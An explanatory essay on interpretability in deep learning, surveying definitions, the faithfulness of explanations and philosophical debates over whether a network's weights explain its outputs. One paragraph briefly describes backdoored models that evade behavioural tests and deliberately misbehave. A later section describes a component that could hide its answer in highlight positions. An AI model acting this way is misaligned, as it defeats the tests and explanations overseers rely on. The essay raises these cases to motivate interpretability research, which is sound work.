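# Interpretability of deep learning models: why researchers seek it, and what counts as an explanation

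## What interpretability means and why people want it

In machine learning, interpretability roughly means that people can understand how a model produces its outputs, though the term's meaning is disputed. A model is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a question, a loan application) into an output (a label, an answer, a score). When a programmer writes such a program by hand, at least one person knows how it works. That isn't guaranteed with deep learning, the method behind chatbots and image classifiers. Engineers write a fairly short training program, which then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

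Researchers want deep learning models to be interpretable, but they have never agreed on what that means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people were using one word for several ideas. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, still found no agreed definition. Some of the disagreement is only about words, but the more serious part is about whether interpretability lies in the model, in an explanation of the model, or in the person trying to understand it.

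### How a neural network computes

A bank might score loan applications from three inputs: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands, and the number of late payments in the past two years.

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × late payments

The bank lends to applicants who score 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and two late payments scores (2 × 40) − (3 × 8) − (10 × 2) = 36, so the bank refuses the loan. The multipliers 2, −3 and −10 are the model's weights.

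A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, does nearly the same sum. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice replaces any negative number with zero:

$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$

The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons come in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last one gives the output. A network with at least two layers between input and output is called deep. The nonlinear step lets the effect of one input depend on all the others, so a late payment might lower one applicant's score by 30 points and leave another's unchanged. Without that step, the layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum like the bank's rule.

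Suppose the bank now replaces its rule with a deep network that reads 200 facts from each applicant's records and has two intermediate layers of 1,000 neurons each. The network has 200,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 weights, or about 1.2 million, far fewer than a large language model has. Training sets these weights, and no person decides what any particular one should be. The engineers start with random weights and feed in past applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. They measure the network's error, and a procedure called backpropagation works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

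The bank can print all 1.2 million weights and, for any application, every activation, but a loan officer could not learn from the printout why an applicant got a low score. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same problem, usually called opacity, in networks that recognise images or play Go. Practitioners can write the code for an image recogniser in under 100 lines, teach it to students, and inspect every weight and activation. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

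Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people need a short description of something to feel that they understand it, and that a network trained on a complicated world may not have one, because its weights mostly hold detail about that world. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, though people have long tried to write one. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret the shrunken networks either. The idea that such networks have no short description is still a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that somebody may find one.

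### What people want it for

The standard way to test a model is to compare its outputs with known right answers. Lipton observed that anyone who asks for interpretability as well as a good test score must want something the score doesn't measure. He sorted the goals he found in the literature into five groups: trust, causality, transfer to new conditions, information, and fair decisions.

Trust is the vaguest reason people give for wanting interpretability. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, testing the model's accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton found two other readings more sensible. People may want assurance that a model serves the real aim as well as the measured one. A crime forecast, for example, can be accurate and still reproduce racial bias from its training data, sending police back to neighbourhoods they already over-police. Or people may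 care which cases a model gets wrong. If it errs only where a human would also err, letting it make the decision adds no errors.

Scientists hope that interpreting a model will help them find causes. But supervised learning (training on inputs paired with right answers) finds associations, such as the one between thalidomide and birth defects, and an unobserved third factor can always explain an association. Interpreting a model can therefore give scientists at most a hypothesis to test.

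The most concrete examples concern transfer, the use of a model in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds a simpler case, an image classifier trained on photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on test photographs from the same source. In both cases, a person who could see what the model relied on would have been warned of a problem that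 the test score did not show.

But a readable model may still fail to transfer. The credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the bank's rule, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers who understand the model can game it by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which improves one of its inputs, the ratio of debt to credit.

A more modest goal is to get useful information from a model. A doctor may learn more from a diagnosis that comes with similar past cases than from the diagnosis alone, even if those cases reveal nothing about how the model reached it. Fairness is a more demanding goal. Courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and an accuracy figure offers little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. Lipton argued that where the law lets people contest an automated decision, a useful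 explanation must make claims that could turn out false and give the person some way to get the decision changed if they do.

A model could satisfy one of these wishes and fail another. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complained that researchers kept citing the demands of doctors and judges without asking them what they wanted. Their answers would probably differ. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, expect a clinician to need the features behind a diagnosis, a developer something that guides a repair, and a policymaker a summary of how the whole system behaves.

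Two other reasons now account for much of the interest in interpretability. One is to check powerful AI systems for hidden problems, an aim that AI laboratories share. Behavioural tests cover a finite number of inputs, so a model with a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) can pass every test that lacks the trigger. Orgad and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fully establish alignment (whether an AI system's goals match the ones people intend) without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. Their argument is about what testing can show in principle, and they note that in practice alignment work still relies on further training and on choosing the data. The most ambitious goal that Sharkey and colleagues discuss is to guarantee that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. They think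 a strong guarantee would take substantial progress.

The other reason is to learn from the networks. Sharkey and colleagues reason that if a network outperforms every tool scientists have designed for some problem, it probably represents something about the world that the scientists do not know. Some researchers train a network on data and then study the network to learn about the data, an approach they call "microscope AI". Some have used it to teach grandmasters new chess concepts.

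### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Lipton divided the proposed approaches to interpretability into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post hoc explanation extracts useful information from a trained model but doesn't have to show how the model works.

In its strictest form, transparency means that a person can simulate the whole model by working through every calculation from the input and the weights in a reasonable time. A person could easily do this for the bank's three-input rule. For the deep network, it would take two weeks of nonstop work at one multiplication a second. The person would then have the applicant's score but no better idea of the reason for it. Size matters more here than the type of model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but too long for anyone to grasp.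 Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A person might instead understand each part of a model separately. In the bank's rule, every input means something and every weight is easy to interpret. For example, each late payment subtracts ten points. But even weights like these can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so we can learn little about vaccines from it.

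Transparency can also apply to the training algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but deep learning has no such guarantee. Lipton adds that humans are not transparent in any of these ways.

People explain their own decisions post hoc, and the methods for explaining networks resemble this. A second program may write a sentence justifying the network's output or find past cases that produced similar activations. For images, researchers often compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, although shifting a single pixel can yield a very different map. All these methods are attractive because the bank can keep its accurate network and explain it afterwards. Lipton worried that developers would end up optimising explanations to satisfy the audience, as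 employers and colleges do when they describe a discriminatory choice as a judgement about "leadership" or "originality". Similar worries led the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to argue for inherently interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for people to follow directly.

The categories overlap, as Lipton acknowledged. Mechanistic interpretability aims for transparency, but it tries to work out the internal algorithm of a network that has already been trained and was not designed to be understood.

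### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation that comes from a separate method can be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

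Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant a low score mainly because of a postcode. A second program, trained on explanations that loan officers wrote in the past, prints "refused because of two late payments". This explanation is plausible, because any loan officer would accept it, but it is not faithful, because the low score came mainly from the postcode. The printout of 1.2 million weights is faithful but not plausible.

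Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge takes it as the real reason for a prediction of reoffending. They also argue that human raters cannot measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. This rules out many studies. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's calculation.

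Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They may delete the words an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or check whether two models with identical outputs receive identical explanations. Each test relies on a disputable assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases because explanations simplify, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of labeling methods faithful or unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that conclusions about faithfulness can still vary across tasks and models, and calls validation an open problem.

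A faithful explanation can also mislead its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. But the selector could in principle determine the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for a good review and the end for a bad one. To test whether such a code was available, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the positions alone. On a set of film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, it reached 69% for one highlighting method and 54% for another. As they note, this does not prove that the predictors used the positions. But nothing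 in the method prevented it, and a reader who assumed that the prediction depended on the meaning of the highlighted words could not have told whether it did.

### Three answers

For the bank's three-input rule, it hardly matters whether interpretability is a property of the model, the explanation or the person's understanding. The rule is simple, an accurate explanation of it is short, and a loan officer can understand both. For deep networks, these three views lead to different conclusions, and evidence can favour one over another.

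*Interpretability is a property of the model.* Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, come close to this view. They locate interpretability mainly in a model's form, so that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant. (They also call the concept "user-defined", so they do not hold the view in a pure state.) *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns something like it into a test. An attribution assigns each input or internal variable a share in the output. The researcher uses those shares to predict how the output will change after an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one of the variables, and then makes the change and measures. The model passes if

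$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi,$

where $\Delta$ is the measured change, $\hat{\Delta}$ the predicted one and $\xi$ a tolerance fixed in advance. The variables must also take part in the calculation that yields the output. In the bank's rule, removing one late payment should add 10 points, and it does, for every applicant who has one. In the deep network the effect may depend on 199 other inputs, and a single figure per input will often miss. What would count for this answer is a network whose parts respond as predicted across many inputs, with different methods arriving at the same parts whoever applies them.

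*Interpretability is a property of an explanation.* Faithfulness fits this answer, since an explanation can be accurate whether or not anybody reads it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets stricter terms for its own field, requiring an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real entities, trace causes, and be open to refutation. Evidence for this answer would be explanations that pass tests they could have failed, while rival explanations of the same output fail them. Ruling out the rivals is harder than it looks. The refused applicant, for example, has a score of 36. Erasing the late payments raises the score to 56, so the bank lends, which supports "refused because of late payments". Erasing the debt instead raises it to 60, which supports "refused because of debt" just as well. Researchers speak of identifiability when only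 one explanation is compatible with the evidence, and this test does not provide it even for a model with three weights.

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a user's understanding. A model is interpretable to a user if, given any input translated into terms the user knows, the user reasons to a conclusion that matches the model's output in the same terms. By this definition, any function is in principle interpretable to somebody. Nobody can check whether a model meets the definition by trying every input, since even an image of 100 black or white pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible versions. *GFGE* (2026) likewise defines interpretability by what an observer can derive.

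People's predictions are the natural evidence for this last answer. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 participants social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants did well even with algorithms built on large language models, if the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When any of those conditions failed, they did little better than chance, even with algorithms that only counted certain terms. So a model's complexity does not determine whether people can predict its behavior.

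Researchers disagree about whether predicting a network's decisions amounts to understanding it. A loan officer who has watched the bank's network for years might predict most of its refusals without knowing that they depend on postcodes. The definition from Barbiero and colleagues compares only conclusions, so every match would count in the officer's favour. Sharkey and colleagues would not count these matches, because they define understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. An experiment that favoured the third answer would need to distinguish understanding from prediction alone, for example by giving the officer applicants from a town the bank has never served, or by asking which of the network's decisions are mistakes.

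## Philosophers' arguments over whether a full description of a network explains it

Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained an 18-layer network to sort mammograms into four grades of breast density, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Its grades matched the radiologists' on 77% of 8,977 test images, and later on 90% of images in a clinic. If the network grades one woman's mammogram as dense, an engineer could write down every weight in the network, the number for each pixel, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable grade. Anyone with enough time could then deduce the grade from these by arithmetic.

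Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that this deduction explains the grade in the same sense that a physicist explains why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet. They concede that most users would find the deduction extremely hard to understand, but they treat that as a separate problem. They are arguing against the common belief that engineers must trade accuracy against explainability. If accurate networks have to be complex, complex networks are harder to explain, and people can only trust what somebody can explain, then making a network more accurate has the odd effect of making it harder to trust. Erasmus and colleagues think the mistaken premise is that complexity makes a network harder to explain.

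### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have offered several accounts of explanation, and Erasmus and colleagues apply four of them to the mammogram network. The oldest is the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948. It holds that scientists explain an event by deducing it from true statements. At least one of these must be a law of nature, or something like a law, and the deduction must fail without it. For example, magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and someone has put a magnet near a steel ball, so the ball moves. In the mammogram case, a statement of how the weights turn inputs into outputs serves as the law, and the pixel values take the place of the magnet. In the bank's three-input rule, the formula serves as the law, and the score of 36 follows from it and the applicant's income, debt and late payments.

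Hempel later added the inductive-statistical account, for events that a law makes probable but not certain. On this account, a mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer if the mutation makes the cancer more probable. Erasmus and colleagues use the account to answer a different question about the network, which is why its grades are usually accurate. They cite the training procedure and the 41,479 mammograms in the training set.

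The other two accounts explain events by their causes. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account (1984) cites the physical processes that led to an event and the points where they interacted. For example, noise cancellation works because one sound wave meets another with the opposite phase. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers who mostly studied biology, want a list, without gaps, of the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, like a textbook diagram of a cell building a protein. For the mammogram network, both accounts would describe signals passing from neuron to neuron until the last layer gives a grade. A new mechanist can also choose the level of detail, from bare inputs and outputs down to the electronics of the chip. Erasmus and colleagues stop at the neurons, since nothing so far suggests that the grade depends on anything specific to the hardware.

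### Complexity, understanding and interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues then defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which is that making an explanation more complex never makes the phenomenon less explainable. They argue for it account by account. For deductions the argument is short. Suppose a result $x$ follows from a law $L$ and some facts $E$, and that $L$ itself follows from a longer list of laws. Then

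$\text{if } L, E \vdash x \;\text{ and }\; L_1, \dots, L_n \vdash L, \;\text{ then }\; L_1, \dots, L_n, E \vdash x,$

where $\vdash$ means "the right side follows from the left". The number of premises makes no difference, so a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. The same goes for a mechanism with a million parts. A longer statistical explanation may give the event a different probability, but the form of the inference stays the same. Even irrelevant additions do no fatal damage. Someone who explains why salt dissolved and adds that a wizard had hexed it has given a worse explanation, but still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their view lets in many bad explanations.

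However, this argument shows only that adding to an explanation cannot stop it from being one. It cannot show that a list of weights is an explanation in the first place. Whether it is one depends entirely on how well the four accounts fit a network.

Even if complexity doesn't make a network less explainable, it does make the network harder to understand. Most of the recent philosophers whom Erasmus and colleagues review hold that understanding something requires both having an explanation and grasping it, and that grasping it depends partly on the person. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist cannot follow. On this view, a person can explain something without understanding it, as students often do.

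Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one, and interpretability as the ability to do this. They illustrate one kind of interpretation with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, $|x|$. Somebody who only cares about positive inputs can replace the explanation "it computes $|x|$" with "it returns the number unchanged". The new explanation is local, because it covers only some of the outputs that the old one did. Another kind is approximation, in which a researcher trains a simpler model, often a decision tree, to imitate the network.

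Approximation brings back a version of the trade-off that Erasmus and colleagues set out to remove. A small tree is easy to read but often disagrees with the network, while a tree that closely imitates a useful network tends to be very large. They accept this as a trade-off between accuracy and understandability. They also point out that a person may understand only one of two mathematically equivalent models, just as they may understand a sentence in one language but not in another. Their definition therefore depends on both the explanation and the person. It doesn't specify which features of an explanation produce understanding, and they acknowledge that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded until those features are known.

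### Is a list of weights a law?

Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI) that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes that produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe them, because everything that has causes is then explainable. It is false if an explanation has to be a true account that somebody can give. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading because people who call for explainable AI are not asking for causes that nobody can state. They therefore need the claim to be true on the second reading, and Páez spends most of the first half of his chapter arguing that it isn't.

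Hempel required laws to be general, so a summary of a finite number of particular facts, such as "every coin in this drawer is copper", doesn't qualify. Páez first argues that a list of weights is such a summary, because it describes one artefact, trained on one dataset for one purpose.

Only part of this objection works. The list does refer to one particular object, which Hempel did not allow in a law. But it is more than a record of past cases, because the weights and the network's layout together fix a grade for every possible mammogram, including those not yet taken. Páez relies on this fact earlier in the chapter, where he compares a trained model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The comparison supports another of his complaints, that the four accounts explain single events while many people want an explanation of the whole network. Hempel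 and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they didn't know how to explain a law, and Páez thinks philosophers are no better placed today. A network's function might be best described as a law with a tiny domain. It is hard to settle whether that is enough for Hempel's account, because philosophers still disagree about what a law is.

The inductive-statistical account is weaker. Páez observes that Erasmus and colleagues have changed what it is supposed to explain, from a single event to an accuracy rate. If they applied it to a single event, they could say only that a reliable network probably gave the right grade, which doesn't explain to a patient how the network reached her grade. They also don't say how details of a training run could amount to statistical laws.

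### Can anyone check the weights?

Hempel also required the premises of an explanation to be true. Páez claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers (the layers between input and output), so nobody can know that a deduction from them is true. He bases this on a textbook result that deep networks are generally not identifiable, meaning that no training set, however large, would rule out all but one setting of their weights.

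For example, swapping two neurons in the same intermediate layer of the bank's deep network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every applicant's score the same. A layer of 1,000 neurons has $1{,}000!$ such orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits. No collection of applications and scores, however large, could reveal which ordering the bank is using.

The result is correct, but Páez's conclusion doesn't follow for anyone who has the network. The bank's engineers don't need to infer the weights from applications and scores, because they can read them directly. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider this one of the peculiarities of the field. Physicists have to work with imperfect instruments, but people who study networks know every weight in advance, can measure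 every activation exactly, and can repeat any experiment with identical results. Their difficulty is turning this complete low-level knowledge into understanding.

Páez's argument does apply to outsiders. A refused applicant, or a regulator who can only submit test applications, cannot confirm that the weights the bank provides are the ones it uses. The engineers face a related problem. Even with every weight, they may find several higher-level accounts of what the weights do, and some researchers have proved that this can happen. But that is a problem of choosing between explanations, and it doesn't make the deduction from the weights false.

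Páez also objects that even a person who could see all the weights could not relate them to the original inputs, because of the nonlinear steps in between. Erasmus and colleagues can agree, since on their view this is a failure of understanding, and they never claimed that the deduction was understandable.

### Is a network a mechanism?

Páez thinks that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy. Salmon's causal processes are physical and carry energy or momentum from place to place, whereas a network passes numbers from one function to another. The chip underneath is physical, but a program may use different parts of it each time it runs, so Páez sees no way to match the electronics to the mathematical steps. He rejects the new mechanist account for the same reason, since its entities and activities also have places and times.

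This objection is strong against Salmon, but it matters less to people who experiment on networks. They can set one activation in the mammogram network to zero, run the network again, and see whether the grade changes. James Woodward's theory of causal explanation is based on this kind of dependence. In his theory, an explanation shows how the outcome would differ if something else had been different, and nothing has to carry energy. Erasmus and colleagues set the theory aside because it requires explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", and they did not want the quality of an explanation to decide whether it is one. Páez finds their choice puzzling because he thinks Woodward's theory fits machine learning more naturally than either of the causal accounts they picked.

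Stefan Buijsman, whom Páez cites here, takes the mathematical nature of networks as a reason to explain them in non-causal terms. Deducing an output from the weights is mathematics, so it could count as such an explanation, but mathematicians often want more from an explanation than a proof. Erasmus and colleagues mention Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map), which is too long for anyone to hold in mind. People who accept the proof can still ask why four colours are enough. In an earlier paper, Buijsman similarly argued that telling people which change to the input would have changed the output helps only if it suggests a reasonable generalisation. "With one late payment fewer, you would have scored 46" does this for the bank's three-input rule, but for its deep network the same sentence might be no guide to any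 other applicant's score.

### Understanding as success in use

Páez thinks the search for a definition of explanation has failed, so he would drop the word and aim for understanding. He takes his standard from philosophers who treat understanding as a skill. People understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to predict the effect of a change, to repair the system, or to exploit it. By this standard, the borrowers who raised their credit limits to improve their FICO scores understood something about FICO's model. One advantage is that researchers can test whether people meet the standard by watching what they do, although the tests must differ because a patient and an engineer need to do different things.

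Páez expects understanding to come mostly from surrogate models, which are simple imitations of a network such as short decision trees or lists of rules. He accepts that these are never exactly right about the network, and borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" to describe them. The experiments he cites only partly support him. Van der Waa and colleagues found that explanations using examples to show what would have changed a system's advice did no better than no explanation. Rules helped people identify the factor behind the advice, but didn't help them predict the system's advice in new situations. If understanding is success in use, people who read the rules gained only some understanding.

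Giving up the demand for truth also carries a risk. Suppose a surrogate of the bank's network uses income where the network uses postcodes. In a town where rich and poor live apart, the surrogate will answer most questions about applicants correctly, and a loan officer who relies on it will seem to understand the network. The error will show when a well-paid applicant moves to a poor district. Páez could reply that the officer's inferences about that applicant fail, so the officer never fully understood the network. But then the test has to include cases where the surrogate and the network give different answers, and finding those cases requires knowing what the network computes.

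### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Erasmus and colleagues that a complete trace of a network's calculation explains its output. They go further and call the trace a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they consider it trivial because every network has one. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three ways to describe an information-processing system: the goal it serves, the algorithm it follows, and the physical or numerical steps that carry out the algorithm. The trace describes the numerical steps, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the algorithm, in a form short enough for people to follow. Being short is not enough, because a compressed computer file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

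Their central claim is that a network which performs well on new data already contains such an explanation. During training it has formed internal representations of its inputs, and it calculates its outputs from them. An idealised description of those calculations is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the network's "ur-explanation", and the researcher's job is to find it. If they are right, then explanations have something to be right or wrong about, beyond the network's outputs. They define explanatory faithfulness accordingly. An explanation $E$ is faithful to a network $M$ over some range of inputs $D$ to the extent that

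$s_i(x) \approx x_i(x) \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and inputs } x \text{ from } D,$

where $x_i$ stands for the network's actual activations at layer $i$ and $s_i$ for the activations that the explanation gives for that layer.

An explanation can predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network works. Suppose the network that outputs absolute values has two neurons, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and adds their results. For an input of 5, the activations are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. A researcher might propose that the network doubles the positive part of $x$ and then subtracts $x$. This gives the right output for every number, since $2\max(0,x) - x = |x|$. But for an input of 5, the proposal's intermediate values, $\max(0,x)$ and $x$, are both 5, while the network's are 5 and 0.

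The definition requires a close match but doesn't specify how to measure closeness, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right precision depends on what people want the explanation for. A more awkward consequence is that the trace they consider trivial is perfectly faithful, because a complete copy of the network matches every activation exactly. An explanation therefore needs something besides faithfulness to be worth having.

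Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions on mechanistic explanations, and a trace of the network's calculation seems to meet all of them. First, the explanation should concern the network alone, not the prompts, tools and other software around it. Second, it should refer to real things. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails this condition. Third, it should go step by step from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" fails because it cites a law and leaves out the steps, although Hempel's account would accept it. Fourth, it should be possible for evidence to show that the explanation is false. These conditions separate mechanistic explanations from other kinds, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the question of what makes one good to later work.

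The condition about real things is the hardest to check, because nobody can look into a network and see a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. Scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it, and the things they mention probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning to networks, whose success on new data would be just as miraculous if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They also apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it describes respond as they should to interventions, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

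The second application is more convincing than the first because it depends on tests of the explanation itself. A model can succeed on new data for the wrong reasons. In Lipton's example, the pneumonia model's accuracy would have badly misled anyone who took it as a sign that the model had found the truth about asthma. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network has only one ur-explanation, but that doesn't follow from either application. A successful explanation gives us reason to think it has captured something real, but another explanation in different terms might succeed equally well.

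Even a unique and faithful explanation would be no use if people couldn't understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a network's concepts "alien" if nobody could ever translate them into human terms. They conjecture that such concepts don't matter much, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for a network's behaviour, given good explanations and enough time. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form, but they say that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak one, and ask others to state it precisely and prove or refute it.

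### Fragments instead of principles

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks what networks understand about the world rather than whether people can understand networks, but the answer bears on what researchers should expect to find inside them. Freeborn says a system understands a property of a thing if it contains a model that tracks real regularities in that property, has a stable connection to the thing, and produces reliable predictions without simply memorising cases. Freeborn argues that networks often meet this standard, but that they usually learn a patchwork of local regularities and seldom a small set of general principles. Freeborn calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis.

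Part of the reasoning is mathematical. A network whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides. Inside each region $P_k$ it is nothing more than a weighted sum plus a constant:

$f(x) = A_k x + b_k \quad \text{for } x \text{ in } P_k.$

The absolute-value network has two regions, returning $x$ for positive numbers and $-x$ for negative ones. The bank's deep network has many more. Within each region it amounts to a simple rule like the one it replaced, but the multipliers differ from one region to the next. A network built this way can still capture a general pattern. Freeborn trained one on points in space around a ring-shaped surface and recovered a connected surface with exactly one hole, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. But the structure doesn't guarantee that the separate rules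 will together express a general principle.

Freeborn's experiment with planetary data shows that what a network learns depends heavily on the form in which it has to express it. Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Johannes Kepler had used to work out that the planet's orbit is an ellipse. One system learned to predict Mars's position in the sky directly from the date. It picked up the repeating pattern, including the periods when Mars appears to move backwards, but it contained no representation of an orbit. The other had to describe the motion as an ellipse around the Sun and could only adjust the ellipse. It found an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit is from a circle) of 0.096, compared with the modern value of 0.093, and the correct year of 687 days. Freeborn acknowledges that the second system succeeded largely because Kepler's main idea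 was built into it.

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchworks. Large networks are flexible enough to hold them. Training improves a network in small steps and is likely to find a rule that works for many cases before one that works for all. Once a patchwork makes few errors, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise it. A study of arithmetic in language models by Nikankin and colleagues is consistent with this account. The models relied on what the researchers called a "bag of heuristics", rather than on memorised answers or general rules. Exceptions include a small network that learned addition with remainders as a single general procedure, but its training penalised large weights and the task had a simple rule to find.

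These findings also help with a dispute in which Erasmus and Brunet defended the indefeasibility thesis. On Philip Kitcher's account, scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of reasoning that they reuse. Prasetya argued in 2022 that networks cannot be explained this way, because each one needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet answered that an explanation need not unify as much as Newton's mechanics does. Freeborn agrees with Prasetya about typical networks, and with Erasmus and Brunet that some networks learn a simple structure that applies everywhere.

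Freeborn doesn't discuss explanatory optimism, and the hypothesis doesn't refute it, because an explanation can still be faithful to a patchwork, and people might understand every patch. But a patchwork may have too many patches to explain briefly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an understandable explanation should be fairly short, and that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights in the network. If larger networks mostly add more unrelated patches, their faithful explanations may grow as fast as the networks do. Lillicrap and Kording suspected something similar about networks that recognise photographs. So far the evidence comes from a few tasks, most of them small, and it doesn't establish how common patchworks are in the largest models.

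### One correct decomposition, or several

Räz (2024) recommends pluralism in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. There are several notions of interpretability and several notions of explanation, and Räz warns against assuming that the two sets match neatly. To keep track of them, Räz asks which part of machine learning a proposed explanation is supposed to explain, and which parts it uses to do so. The parts include the data, the trained model, the input-output function the model computes, and the training procedure.

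Sorting explanations this way makes some of the disagreement between Erasmus and Páez look smaller. The deduction of a mammogram's grade uses the model and one image to explain one output. The inductive-statistical explanation uses the data and the training procedure to explain how accurate the function is. A surrogate tree is meant to explain the whole function, and it may use only inputs and outputs. An explanation can succeed at one of these tasks without helping with the others. Räz also uses the scheme to correct the common claim that people affected by a decision don't care how the model works inside. An applicant may not want the bank's network explained but still need an explanation of their refusal that draws on the network's inner workings.

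The same applicant might ask "why was I refused?" or "why was I refused when people with similar records were accepted?" The second question includes a contrast, and a good answer to it can leave out most of what the network does. Räz doesn't think every explanation needs a contrast. Räz also thinks that whether an explanation is good depends partly, but not entirely, on the audience. An explanation that misdescribes the network is bad even if it satisfies the applicant.

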